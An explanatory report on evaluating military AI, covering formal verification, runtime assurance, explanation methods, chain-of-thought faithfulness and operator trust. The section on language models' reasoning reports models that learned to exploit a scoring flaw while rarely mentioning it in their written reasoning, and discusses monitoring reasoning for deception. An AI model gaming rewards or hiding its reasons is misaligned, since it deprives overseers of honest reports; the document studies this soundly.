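Researchers can verify a property called local robustness. For example, they take one photograph of a bus and prove that no small change to its pixels alters the label. The proof helps against an enemy who has broken into the video link, but not against one who uses nets or tarpaulins, because a limit on pixel changes doesn't describe their effects well. It covers only that photograph and its near copies, so it doesn't extend to new photographs of other buses. It also doesn't show that the label is correct, since a verifier can prove the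 same property for a recogniser that mislabels the bus as a tank.

Formal verification is even less able to prove that a system is "trustworthy". A system deserves reliance only for a particular use by particular people, and a verifier would need a specification of both. A supplier who advertises a "formally verified" recogniser has proved something narrower, and the buyer should ask exactly what the supplier proved.

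### Proving the software around the model

The learned model is only one part of a drone's software. Other parts decode the video, read radio messages, store the mission plan and move the control surfaces. Programmers wrote these parts line by line, and engineers have decades of experience proving properties of such code.

In February 2017 Boeing flew an uncrewed version of its Little Bird helicopter in Arizona, as part of a DARPA programme on software that resists hacking. Gerwin Klein and colleagues describe the flight in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018). The helicopter's mission computer ran on seL4, an operating system kernel with a mathematical proof that it does what its specification requires. The kernel keeps programs from interfering with one another. During the flight, malicious software attacked from the camera system and from an infected USB stick. It took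 over some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the helicopter. The test involved no learned model, but the same arrangement could keep a hijacked recognition model on a drone away from the flight controls.

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for a kernel of under 10,000 lines, which is why few programmes attempted anything like it. AI has now changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, in a project with the verification firm Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

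The team started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a general statement and tried to prove it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show the compiled program finishes normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover 239 entry points in the libraries and assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Statements that turned out to be false revealed bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

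A human reader could not check 180 million lines, so a small program called a proof checker goes through every step and rejects any that does not follow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that this makes proof writing unusually well suited to language models, because a model that invents a bad step has to try again.

Other AI-written proofs establish more than the absence of crashes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof covering all of xv6, a small operating system kernel used for teaching. AI agents wrote 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code, or about 240 per line, and the project took 102 days from the first idea. It uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. The proof relies on a mathematical model of the processor, and the project found a bug there too, which shows that these human-written models can be wrong.

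If proofs took less work to produce, the buyer of a drone could ask for proofs about the video decoder and the message reader, which an enemy can reach from outside, and check them without having to trust the supplier. The supplier could redo the proofs after each update instead of once in the life of the product. AI is also improving the tools for verifying neural networks. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems without a recorded error.

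Even when proofs are easy to produce, someone must still decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but independent evidence supports their argument. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a set of programming problems used to test whether AI can write proven code. Of the 161 official specifications, 80 were arguably wrong, and the set's creators accepted each of these findings. A program that satisfies a wrong specification will still pass the proof checker.

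People keep control of the specification even when they delegate the rest of the work. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), AI agents wrote most of the proof about a processor design. They could invent intermediate steps freely but needed the researchers' approval to change the agreed design or specification. The researchers read about 500 lines of definitions themselves. A defence buyer's own engineers could read that much for an important component.

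Verifying the decoder and the kernel does not address the recogniser's main weakness, which is misclassification. The recogniser can still label a tank under a painted net "civilian" when the decoder processes every byte correctly and the kernel keeps every program isolated.

### Runtime assurance

When engineers cannot prove that a learned component behaves well, they can sometimes prove that its mistakes will not push the system past a safety limit. In runtime assurance, a simple monitor checks the learned component as it runs and switches control to a simple backup when the system nears a limit. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup without assuming anything about the learned component.

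Suppose a learned autopilot flies the surveillance drone, which must never cross a border. The drone flies at 30 metres per second, and the backup is a steady turn away from the border at a bank angle of 45 degrees. The radius of that turn is the speed squared divided by gravity, 900 ÷ 9.81, or about 92 metres. If the monitor needs half a second to react, the drone covers another 15 metres, and its position estimate may be off by 10 metres, so the monitor has to take over about 117 metres from the border. A tailwind of 10 metres per second would carry the drone roughly 50 metres further during the turn, so the engineers also have to state the strongest wind for which the guarantee holds.

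This proof needs some school physics and a few variables, and it holds however badly the autopilot behaves. It also holds after the autopilot is retrained, because the monitor does not depend on what the autopilot has learned. This is a large advantage over test results, which apply only to the version tested.

The US Air Force has used the same idea to protect human pilots since 2014, when it began fitting F-16 fighters with a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It has saved several pilots, including some who had passed out in hard turns. Its designers had to make it wait until almost the last moment, because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them.

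In December 2022, DARPA and the Air Force began flying a modified F-16, the X-62A, with learned software at the controls. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, and the methods of the time could not have proved or tested the learned part at that pace. Safety pilots were aboard to take over if needed, and they never had to during the dogfights. That is encouraging about the software, but it doesn't show whether the pilots would have reacted in time. To find out whether a backup works, testers have to provoke the failures it is meant to catch.

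Runtime assurance works when a simple monitor can detect the danger and a safe action is available. A warship under missile attack may have no safe action. The monitor also relies on its own sensors. If an enemy feeds a drone a false satellite position, a monitor meant to keep it from crossing a border will turn it back at the wrong place, even though the monitor is behaving as proved.

A monitor for the recogniser could do even less. It can enforce the operating conditions by checking the sun's angle, the drone's height and the sharpness of the picture, and withholding labels whenever any of these falls outside the range that the buyer's claim covers. To catch a bus labelled as a tank, it would have to recognise buses, which would make it another recogniser with the same weaknesses.

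### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending proof from components to the behaviour of whole AI systems. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee may be a probability, such as less than one chance in a million of a given harm.

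The case for formal verification is that testing cannot show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough. The specification also need not describe the whole job. "The drone stays in its corridor and releases no weapon without a human command" leaves out everything about recognising vehicles but still rules out some terrible outcomes. The case has become stronger since 2024, because the AI-written proofs of 2026 largely removed the objection that proofs on this scale would take centuries of expert work.

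The more serious objection is that a proof covers only a model of the world, which may be inaccurate. A processor follows its published design almost perfectly, so a proof about the design is strong evidence about how the chip will behave. No such design exists for a valley with villagers, weather and an enemy in it. Even drones are hard to model. The 2026 competition included 80 problems about whether a learned controller would bring a small four-rotor drone back to steady flight. The best tools settled all of them, proving 68 and disproving 12, but the drone moved in only two dimensions, and its physics came from a small neural network trained to imitate the equations of flight.

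Supporters can reply that a world model need not be exact if it errs on the side of caution. It can allow for any wind up to a limit, or any movement by other vehicles up to their top speed, and a runtime monitor can stop the system if events depart from the model. This works for the border example, where a few generous margins cover what could go wrong, but less well for weapons and targets. A cautious model of an enemy has to include every deception the enemy might try, and the more it includes, the fewer actions anyone can prove safe. In the extreme case, a drone could be proved never to contribute to an attack on a bus only if it stayed on the ground.

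## Judging whether explanations are true and useful

Many suppliers add software that explains each output, because a proof that small pixel changes cannot alter a label doesn't explain why the recogniser assigned that label. Suppose the recogniser labels a vehicle on a mountain road "military", and the software highlights a long thin shape above the cab. This gives the analyst something to check, provided the shape really influenced the label.

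### Three meanings of "explainable"

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model did. It is useful if people make better decisions with it than without it, and satisfying if people like it. Suppliers use "explainable" for all three, but an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

Suppose a recogniser has learned that vehicles on dirt tracks are usually military, but the software explains its classification by highlighting a thin shape that looks like a gun barrel. Analysts will like this explanation because they would have looked for a gun barrel themselves, but it is false because the recogniser relied on the dirt track. A printout of every multiplication in the network would be perfectly faithful, but no analyst could use it.

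*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) discusses an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Software produced two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it was a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it was a flute. The heatmaps were almost identical. Someone who saw only the husky heatmap would probably have found it convincing, though it didn't distinguish the right answer from an absurd one.

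A buyer therefore has to specify which meaning the contract covers. The European working group's measure is how relevant the information is to preset questions, so it would not detect an explanation that is relevant but false.

### How the common methods work

Suppose the recogniser gives a picture of a tank a military score of 0.9 out of 1. Testers grey out the barrel, the tracks or both in the picture, then run the recogniser again.

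| Parts left visible | Military score |
|---|---|
| Barrel and tracks | 0.9 |
| Barrel only | 0.9 |
| Tracks only | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

The simplest explanation comes from hiding one part at a time. Hiding the barrel lowers the score by 0.2, and hiding the tracks doesn't change it.

A saliency map shows how much the score would change if each individual pixel became very slightly brighter. The software calculates this by working backwards through the network, as in training, and then colours the pixels with the largest effects. This is fast, but it measures only the effect of tiny changes. Where the score has levelled off, as it has here once the barrel is visible, the map may leave the tracks dark even though they could produce a score of 0.7 by themselves.

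LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, needs no access to the network's parameters. It divides the picture into patches, makes many copies with random patches hidden, and runs the recogniser on each copy. It then fits a simple formula that adds a fixed amount to the score for each visible patch. Copies that closely resemble the original count for more in the fit. Suppose the original has a weight of 1, the copies with one part hidden have a weight of 0.5 and the copy with both hidden has a weight of 0.1. The best-fitting formula is then

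score = 0.50 + 0.32 (if the barrel is visible) + 0.12 (if the tracks are visible)

The two added amounts are the explanation. If all four copies had equal weight, the amounts would be 0.5 and 0.3.

Shapley values come from a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The software starts with everything hidden, reveals the parts one by one in every possible order, and averages what each part adds to the score. If the barrel comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, and the tracks then add nothing. If the tracks come first, they add 0.6 and the barrel adds 0.2. The barrel's average is therefore (0.8 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and the tracks' average is (0 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.3. The two values always sum to the total rise, here 0.8. A picture divided into 50 patches has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, so in practice the software estimates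 the averages from a sample of orders.

| Method | Importance of barrel | Importance of tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding one part at a time | 0.2 | 0 |
| LIME, with the unequal weights above | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.3 |

These calculations are all correct, and their results differ because the methods define importance differently. The four scores in the first table completely describe how the recogniser responds to the two parts, so no further fact about it could settle whether the importance of the tracks is 0, 0.12 or 0.3. This is one reason testers usually have no ground truth for an explanation. Another is that there is no independent record of the model's reasons.

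### Tests of faithfulness

When testers have no correct explanation to compare against, they look for signs that an explanation is wrong. One test removes the inputs that the explanation ranks as important. If hiding the top tenth of the pixels cuts the military score from 0.9 to 0.3, and hiding a random tenth cuts it only to 0.8, the top-ranked pixels do affect the score more than random ones.

When the pixels that an explanation marks as important are greyed out, the recogniser's score may fall because it never saw tanks with grey holes during training. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues dealt with this by retraining the network on pictures with those pixels removed. Several popular explanation methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. However, the retrained network is a different one, so the result is weaker evidence about the original.

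Julius Adebayo and colleagues published another test in 2018. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and produced new saliency maps at each stage. A network with random parameters has learned nothing about tanks, so a map that explains the trained network should change. Maps from some methods did, but those from others, including guided backpropagation, stayed much the same and resembled the output of a program that traces edges. Such a map can look convincing because a person would also look at the outline of a tank. A method that fails this test is a poor choice for explaining a model's decisions, but passing shows only that the method's maps depend on what the network learned.

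Testers can also compare the explanations that different methods produce. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues proposed several measures of agreement, such as the share of top-ranked features that two explanations have in common. If two methods each list five patches of the tank picture and three patches appear on both lists, the agreement is 60 per cent. The team found that popular methods often disagreed. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreement in their work. The interviewees had no principled way to resolve it, so some picked a favourite method. Agreement between explanations is weak evidence that they are correct, since LIME and Shapley values both rely on hiding patches and could share the same error.

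Testers can partly check whether an explanation is true by training a model to rely on a known feature, then seeing whether the explanation identifies it. Ribeiro's team trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, and 10 said they trusted it. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cause of the predictions rose from 12 to 25.

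The drone's testers could do something similar by adding a small painted mark to every military vehicle in a set of training photographs. They would first confirm that adding the mark to a bus changes its label, then check whether the explanation highlights the mark. If it does, the method can find an obvious cause, though it might still miss a subtle one. They would also need to repeat the test in field conditions. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) warn in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that explanations of object detectors often get worse when the data shift, which is also when the detectors tend to fail.

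### Tests with people

To find out whether explanations are useful, researchers have to run a controlled study. They could randomly assign analysts to three groups: one that sees only the recogniser's labels, one that also sees real explanations, and one that sees the labels with explanations taken from other pictures. The last group matters because people may slow down and look harder whenever something is highlighted. If the mismatched explanations help as much as the real ones, the improvement doesn't come from the content of the explanations.

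Such a study needs about 900 independent decisions from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 80 to 85 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Decisions by the same analyst tend to be similar, so the true number is higher. Researchers also have to include enough wrong labels, because an explanation that makes people accept every label will look helpful if nearly all the labels are right.

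Some studies instead ask people to predict what the model will do. This tests how well they understand the model, not how well they do the job. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides looking back on DARPA's programme of that name, describes a study in which radiologists saw examples chosen to explain how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. The radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose the condition.

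That programme was the largest military effort on the subject. It ran from 2017 to 2021, and Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* quotes its goal as helping users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) lists questions that a user should be able to answer, including why the system did not do something else, when it will fail and how to correct an error. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes three lines of work: developing models that are easier to explain, finding better ways to present explanations, and studying the psychology of what makes an explanation effective.

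The programme's studies involved about 12,700 participants. Turek reports that they preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. But a preference survey would have missed most of the effects explanations had on performance. Explanations improved it only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse.

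About 10,800 of the participants took part unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They were not military analysts under time pressure, and Turek's slides don't give the size of the effects. The broad findings are plausible, but a buyer can't use them to estimate how much a heatmap would help a drone unit. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, which reports lessons from one of the programme's teams, concludes that explanations have to be closely tailored to their setting. It also found that many game-playing agents that seemed to perform well were too brittle to explain.

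The evidence that explanations help engineers is more concrete. One technique corrected some of a model's mistakes by comparing the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the model had used in training. It raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on similar-looking aircraft and from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on birds. Another tool helped people find backdoors in poisoned image classifiers, and as of September 2020, a person using it did better than automated detectors.

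There is still little research on military users. An occasional paper from the Australian Army Research Centre examined AI that tracks and labels objects on a screen, as the recogniser does. It found little empirical evidence for the assumption that such labels reduce errors or improve ethical decisions on the battlefield. If an explanation is added to each label, the assumption that it helps users also needs testing.

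### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model can explain its output in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read than a heatmap. Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. An intelligence assistant of this kind might write that it ranked a convoy first because of the convoy's route and radio traffic. This explanation is faithful only if the route and radio traffic actually affected the ranking.

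Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models acknowledged hints significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

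Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger test on 12 models with public parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five kinds written as text led models to switch to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those in which they appeared. The rate at which the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a poor predictor of this rate.

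The figures depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4 per cent. The rate rose to 82.6 per cent when a panel of language models also judged the cases that the search had missed. A single, stricter language-model judge, which had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, gave 69.7 per cent.

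| Kind of hint | Acknowledged, by keyword search plus panel | Acknowledged, by stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| An expert believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Hidden data contain this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

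The expert hint accounted for about a third of the disagreements between these two methods, more than any other hint. In 883 cases, the panel method counted the reasoning as faithful and the stricter judge did not, usually because the reasoning mentioned the expert but did not seem to depend on the expert's opinion. The reverse happened in two cases. The methods also ranked the 12 models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one and seventh by the other. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise it as the most faithful by citing only the method that ranked it first.

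A user who reads only the final answer learns much less than one who also reads the working. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the working in about 87.5 per cent of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent for the working and zero for the final answer. A force that buys an intelligence assistant should therefore insist on access to the working and keep a record of it.

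These experiments used exam questions with obvious hints, and the results could be better or worse for an assistant summarising intelligence reports. More worryingly, when Chen's team trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned a higher reward, the models learned to exploit it, but this appeared in their written reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that written reasoning can still be valuable for catching misbehaviour, even if it is an incomplete account of the model's computation. That seems right for monitoring, since a written plan to deceive is a useful warning, though the absence of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

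Testers can often check whether something influenced a model's output without relying on the model's explanation. If they suspect that a planted document moved the convoy up the list, they can remove the document and run the assistant several more times. If the convoy then regularly ranks lower, the document mattered, whatever reasons the assistant gave.

### Whether military AI needs to be explainable

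In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, bases the legal argument for requiring explanations on the rules of targeting. Those rules require commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh an attack's expected civilian harm against its military advantage, and take feasible precautions, including verifying the target. Sullivan argues that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information led the system to recommend it and how the system weighed that information. The difficulty is greatest when the commander must decide whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting, because that judgment depends on the circumstances.

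Explanations also matter for accountability. The Asser Institute's *New publication* (2024) points out that courts struggle to blame people for outcomes they could not reasonably have foreseen. If nobody understands why a weapon behaves as it does, all its errors may count as unforeseeable. Engineers also need explanations to diagnose faults, such as an image classifier identifying wolves by the snow behind them.

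Wood, a philosopher, accepts the point about engineers but thinks explanations have much less value in combat. When a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read them. An operator who supervises one has little time, and an explanation short enough to read will leave out subtle factors that affected the decision. Wood also fears that commanders will treat explainability as a formality and give the system to people who barely know it.

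Wood instead proposes treating the operator like the handler of a combat dog. A handler cannot see into the dog's mind but has trained with it long enough to know when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may know more about dogs in general but predict this dog's behavior less well. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) extends the argument to trust. An opaque system that works across a great many test conditions and holds back when a target is unclear can earn trust in the same way as other people, whose minds are also opaque. Wood accepts that well-designed explanations can still reduce some risks.

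The analogy has limits. A confused dog often shows it, but a learned model may not. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains that a model still produces an output for inputs far from its training data, and can be confidently wrong in ways that seem senseless to people. A handler also learns from seeing the dog's mistakes, but the drone's analyst may never find out that a "military" lorry was carrying melons. After a year of use, the analyst could be familiar with the system without knowing much about its errors. A software update can also change a recogniser overnight, and nothing comparable happens to a dog.

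Wood's supporters could answer that joint training should include difficult cases with known answers, and that handlers should retrain after each update. They could add that explanations may also fail in unfamiliar conditions, as Lindelauf and Meerveld's warning suggests.

In reply to the legal argument, they also say that a commander verifying that a vehicle is a tank needs the original footage, and perhaps a second sensor, more than a heatmap. A false but fluent explanation could make verification worse. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, warns that plausible explanations can replace evidence in security work. Dykstra instead accepts that people will understand these systems only in part, and requires a stated scope with explicit assumptions, evidence that people can inspect, a responsible person, a list of what remains unknown, a way to intervene, and upkeep as the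 system changes. An investigator could then establish who approved an attack, on what evidence and with which software version, even if nobody could explain the network's calculations.

This reply is convincing for the vehicle recogniser, because the analyst can look at the vehicle. It is much weaker for a system that combines phone records, movements and contacts into a score for how likely somebody is to be a fighter. A commander can't check that score by looking at a single picture. Tested performance can't easily replace an explanation either, because testers seldom know for certain who was a fighter and so lack a reliable test oracle. The commander at least needs to know which records contributed most to the score, and testers need to confirm their effect by removing those records and running the system again.

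Kwik and van Engers (2023) argue in *Performance or Explainability?* that the law of armed conflict sets a minimum for both performance and explainability, and that once a system meets both, performance should come first. On this view, if two recognisers meet both minimums, the buyer should choose the one that mislabels fewer buses, even if its explanations are poorer. The minimum for explainability is hard to set when the methods don't measure the same thing. A buyer could base it on a task, for example by requiring that investigators using only the system's records can identify the cause of at least eight out of ten planted faults within a day.

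## Measuring whether operators trust the system appropriately

An analyst decides which vehicles to report, so a false military label from the recogniser does harm only if the analyst accepts it. Testers therefore have to measure the analyst's trust as well as the recogniser's accuracy, and high trust is not necessarily a good result. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, point out that suppliers generally have an interest in maximising trust, whereas testers should find out whether the system deserves it.

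### Trust that matches the system

In the standard account, *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as accepting a label. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on.

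Calibrated trust avoids two mistakes. Too much trust leads people to rely on a system when they shouldn't. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads people to reject a system that would have helped them, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

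Lee and See also ask how finely trust follows changes in capability. In the earlier example, the recogniser mislabelled 0.05 per cent of civilian vehicles by day and 1 per cent at dusk. An analyst who trusts it equally at both times may have about the right level of trust on average, but will check too little at dusk. Lee and See call this low temporal specificity. An analyst can also have low functional specificity, for example by trusting the recogniser to identify ambulances because it identifies tanks well.

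### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three airmen. In both cases the system had misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators had the ability and time to examine the tracks and stop the engagement, but they had been trained to trust the system instead of questioning it.

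The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado similarly found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. But it also found that the crew had only about a minute to decide, and it listed other causes, including a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment and overly broad criteria for classifying a track as a missile. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace full of friendly aircraft. The operators' reliance on the system was therefore one cause among several, and they had been trained to rely on it.

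The system's successes probably made the problem worse. Razin and Alexander note that Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in 2003. That record was good evidence of how the system handled missiles but little evidence of how it would classify a friendly aircraft. The Army's prewar tests had included tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights, while allied aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the war.

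### Questionnaires, behaviour and body signals

Researchers have proposed more than 60 questionnaires for measuring trust in machines. The most widely used one first appeared in a US Air Force report, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), and was published in a journal in 2000. People rate how much they agree with 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive".

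The Trust in Automated Systems Survey is more popular than its quality warrants. *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review in the HRI Scale Database, notes that the developers tested single words and then turned them into statements, and that it is unclear whether they tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues reported in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* (2019) that the original version skews answers towards trust, so a high average score reported by a supplier may partly reflect that bias.

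The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, developed a shorter scale called the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Porter and Fealing (2022) explain in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that until recently defence researchers could judge trust only by watching whether people relied on a system. TOAST has four statements about how well the person understands the system and five about how well it performs. This split is useful because an analyst who rates the recogniser's performance highly but doesn't understand its limits is a likely candidate for overtrust.

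Questionnaires can't measure calibration by themselves. An analyst's average rating of six out of seven could be too high for one recogniser and too low for another, so testers must compare the rating with the recogniser's actual performance. Questionnaires also miss anything people aren't aware of or would rather not admit to a commanding officer.

Testers can count how often operators hand a task to the automation, follow its prompts or override it, and time how long they take to respond. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues that testers need to look at reliance case by case, because a person may trust a system that agrees with them without assessing its advice. But behaviour doesn't reveal the reason for it. An analyst who accepts the system's label "tank" may have recognised the tank without relying on the system.

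To find out whether the recogniser's label changes analysts' decisions, testers can ask them to classify each vehicle before they see that label. If an analyst answers "civilian", then sees the label "military" and switches, the label changed the decision. But this takes longer than normal work and may make analysts defend their first answer, so testers might do it for only part of the trial.

Testers can record heart rate and sweating continuously without interrupting anybody, but these measures mainly reflect arousal. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) left them out because arousal is closer to stress than to trust. An analyst under mortar fire will have a fast pulse whatever the recogniser is doing. Eye tracking is somewhat more direct, since people tend to look less often at an automated system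 they think performs well, but a glance at the screen doesn't prove that anyone checked the label.

### How well stated trust predicts behaviour

Trust questionnaires don't predict reliance well enough for testers to use them in place of expensive trials. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it.

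Ranes and colleagues, at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, found no link between trust questionnaire scores and how 17 military aviators used automation. Each aviator completed four trials of a simulated flying job with several simultaneous tasks, where the automation was either 70 or 90 per cent reliable. They filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology, and the Jian checklist after each trial. The kind of task did predict use, as the aviators were more likely to hand over changeable tasks such as tracking and managing resources. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but its result fits the larger review.

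Pooling results can also mislead when the groups differ. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of people fact-checking with AI help, found a correlation of 0.425 between trust and agreement with the AI across all participants, so trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in agreement. But when participants were grouped by the kind of explanation they saw, the correlation was negative in all three groups, and clearly so in two. A force that pooled results from units with different displays could likewise find a link between trust and agreement that disappears or reverses within each unit.

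### An exercise with 200 labels

Suppose testers show the analyst 200 labelled vehicles, 20 of them deliberately mislabelled. The analyst accepts 176 of the 180 correct labels and 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

The acceptance rate is 190 ÷ 200, or 95 per cent, but this doesn't distinguish right labels from wrong ones. Over-reliance is the share of wrong labels that the analyst accepts, here 14 ÷ 20, or 70 per cent. Under-reliance is the share of right labels that the analyst rejects, here 4 ÷ 180, or about 2 per cent. With only two possible labels, rejecting one means choosing the other, so the analyst and the recogniser together make 14 + 4 = 18 errors, two fewer than the recogniser would have made alone.

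The acceptance rate conceals most of this, as a comparison with three imaginary analysts shows.

| Analyst | Acceptance | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The analyst in the exercise | 95% | 70% | 2% | 18 |
| Rejects one label in 20 at random | 95% | 95% | 5% | 28 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | 20 |

Two of these analysts have the same acceptance rate, but one makes ten more errors than the other. The analyst who accepts everything without looking does better than the one who rejects at random.

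The result also depends on how often the recogniser is wrong, which in the exercise was one label in ten. If it were one in 100 in service, and the analyst's two rates stayed the same, then out of 10,000 labels the analyst would accept 70 of the 100 wrong ones and reject 220 of the 9,900 right ones. The team would make 290 errors, nearly three times as many as the recogniser alone. With these rates, the analyst reduces total errors only if more than about 7 per cent of the labels are wrong. Because false military labels matter more than missed military vehicles, testers should also report the two kinds of error separately.

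Twenty wrong labels are also too few for a precise figure. One standard method adds two acceptances and two rejections to the count, making 16 out of 24, and then calculates

0.667 ± 1.96 × √(0.667 × 0.333 ÷ 24) = 0.667 ± 0.189

The 95 per cent interval for over-reliance therefore runs from about 48 to 86 per cent, so the analyst might catch anywhere from about half of the recogniser's mistakes to only one in seven. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side would take about 80 wrong labels. A buyer who wants to show that over-reliance is below 10 per cent would need at least 29 wrong labels, with the analyst accepting none of them. If one analyst makes all the decisions, the result applies only to that analyst, not to the whole unit.

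### Good systems hide misplaced trust

Testers have to plant errors to find out what analysts do when the recogniser fails, because real errors are rare in a good recogniser and become rarer as it improves. If the recogniser produces two false military labels a day, collecting 20 takes ten days. If a better version makes a tenth as many errors, it takes 100 days. Someone also has to establish the true identity of every vehicle to know which labels were false.

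A commander can't tell from acceptance rates in normal use whether analysts are checking the system's labels carefully or approving them routinely. If 99.9 per cent of labels are right, an analyst who checks every vehicle perfectly accepts 99.9 per cent of them, and one who presses "accept" without looking accepts 100 per cent.

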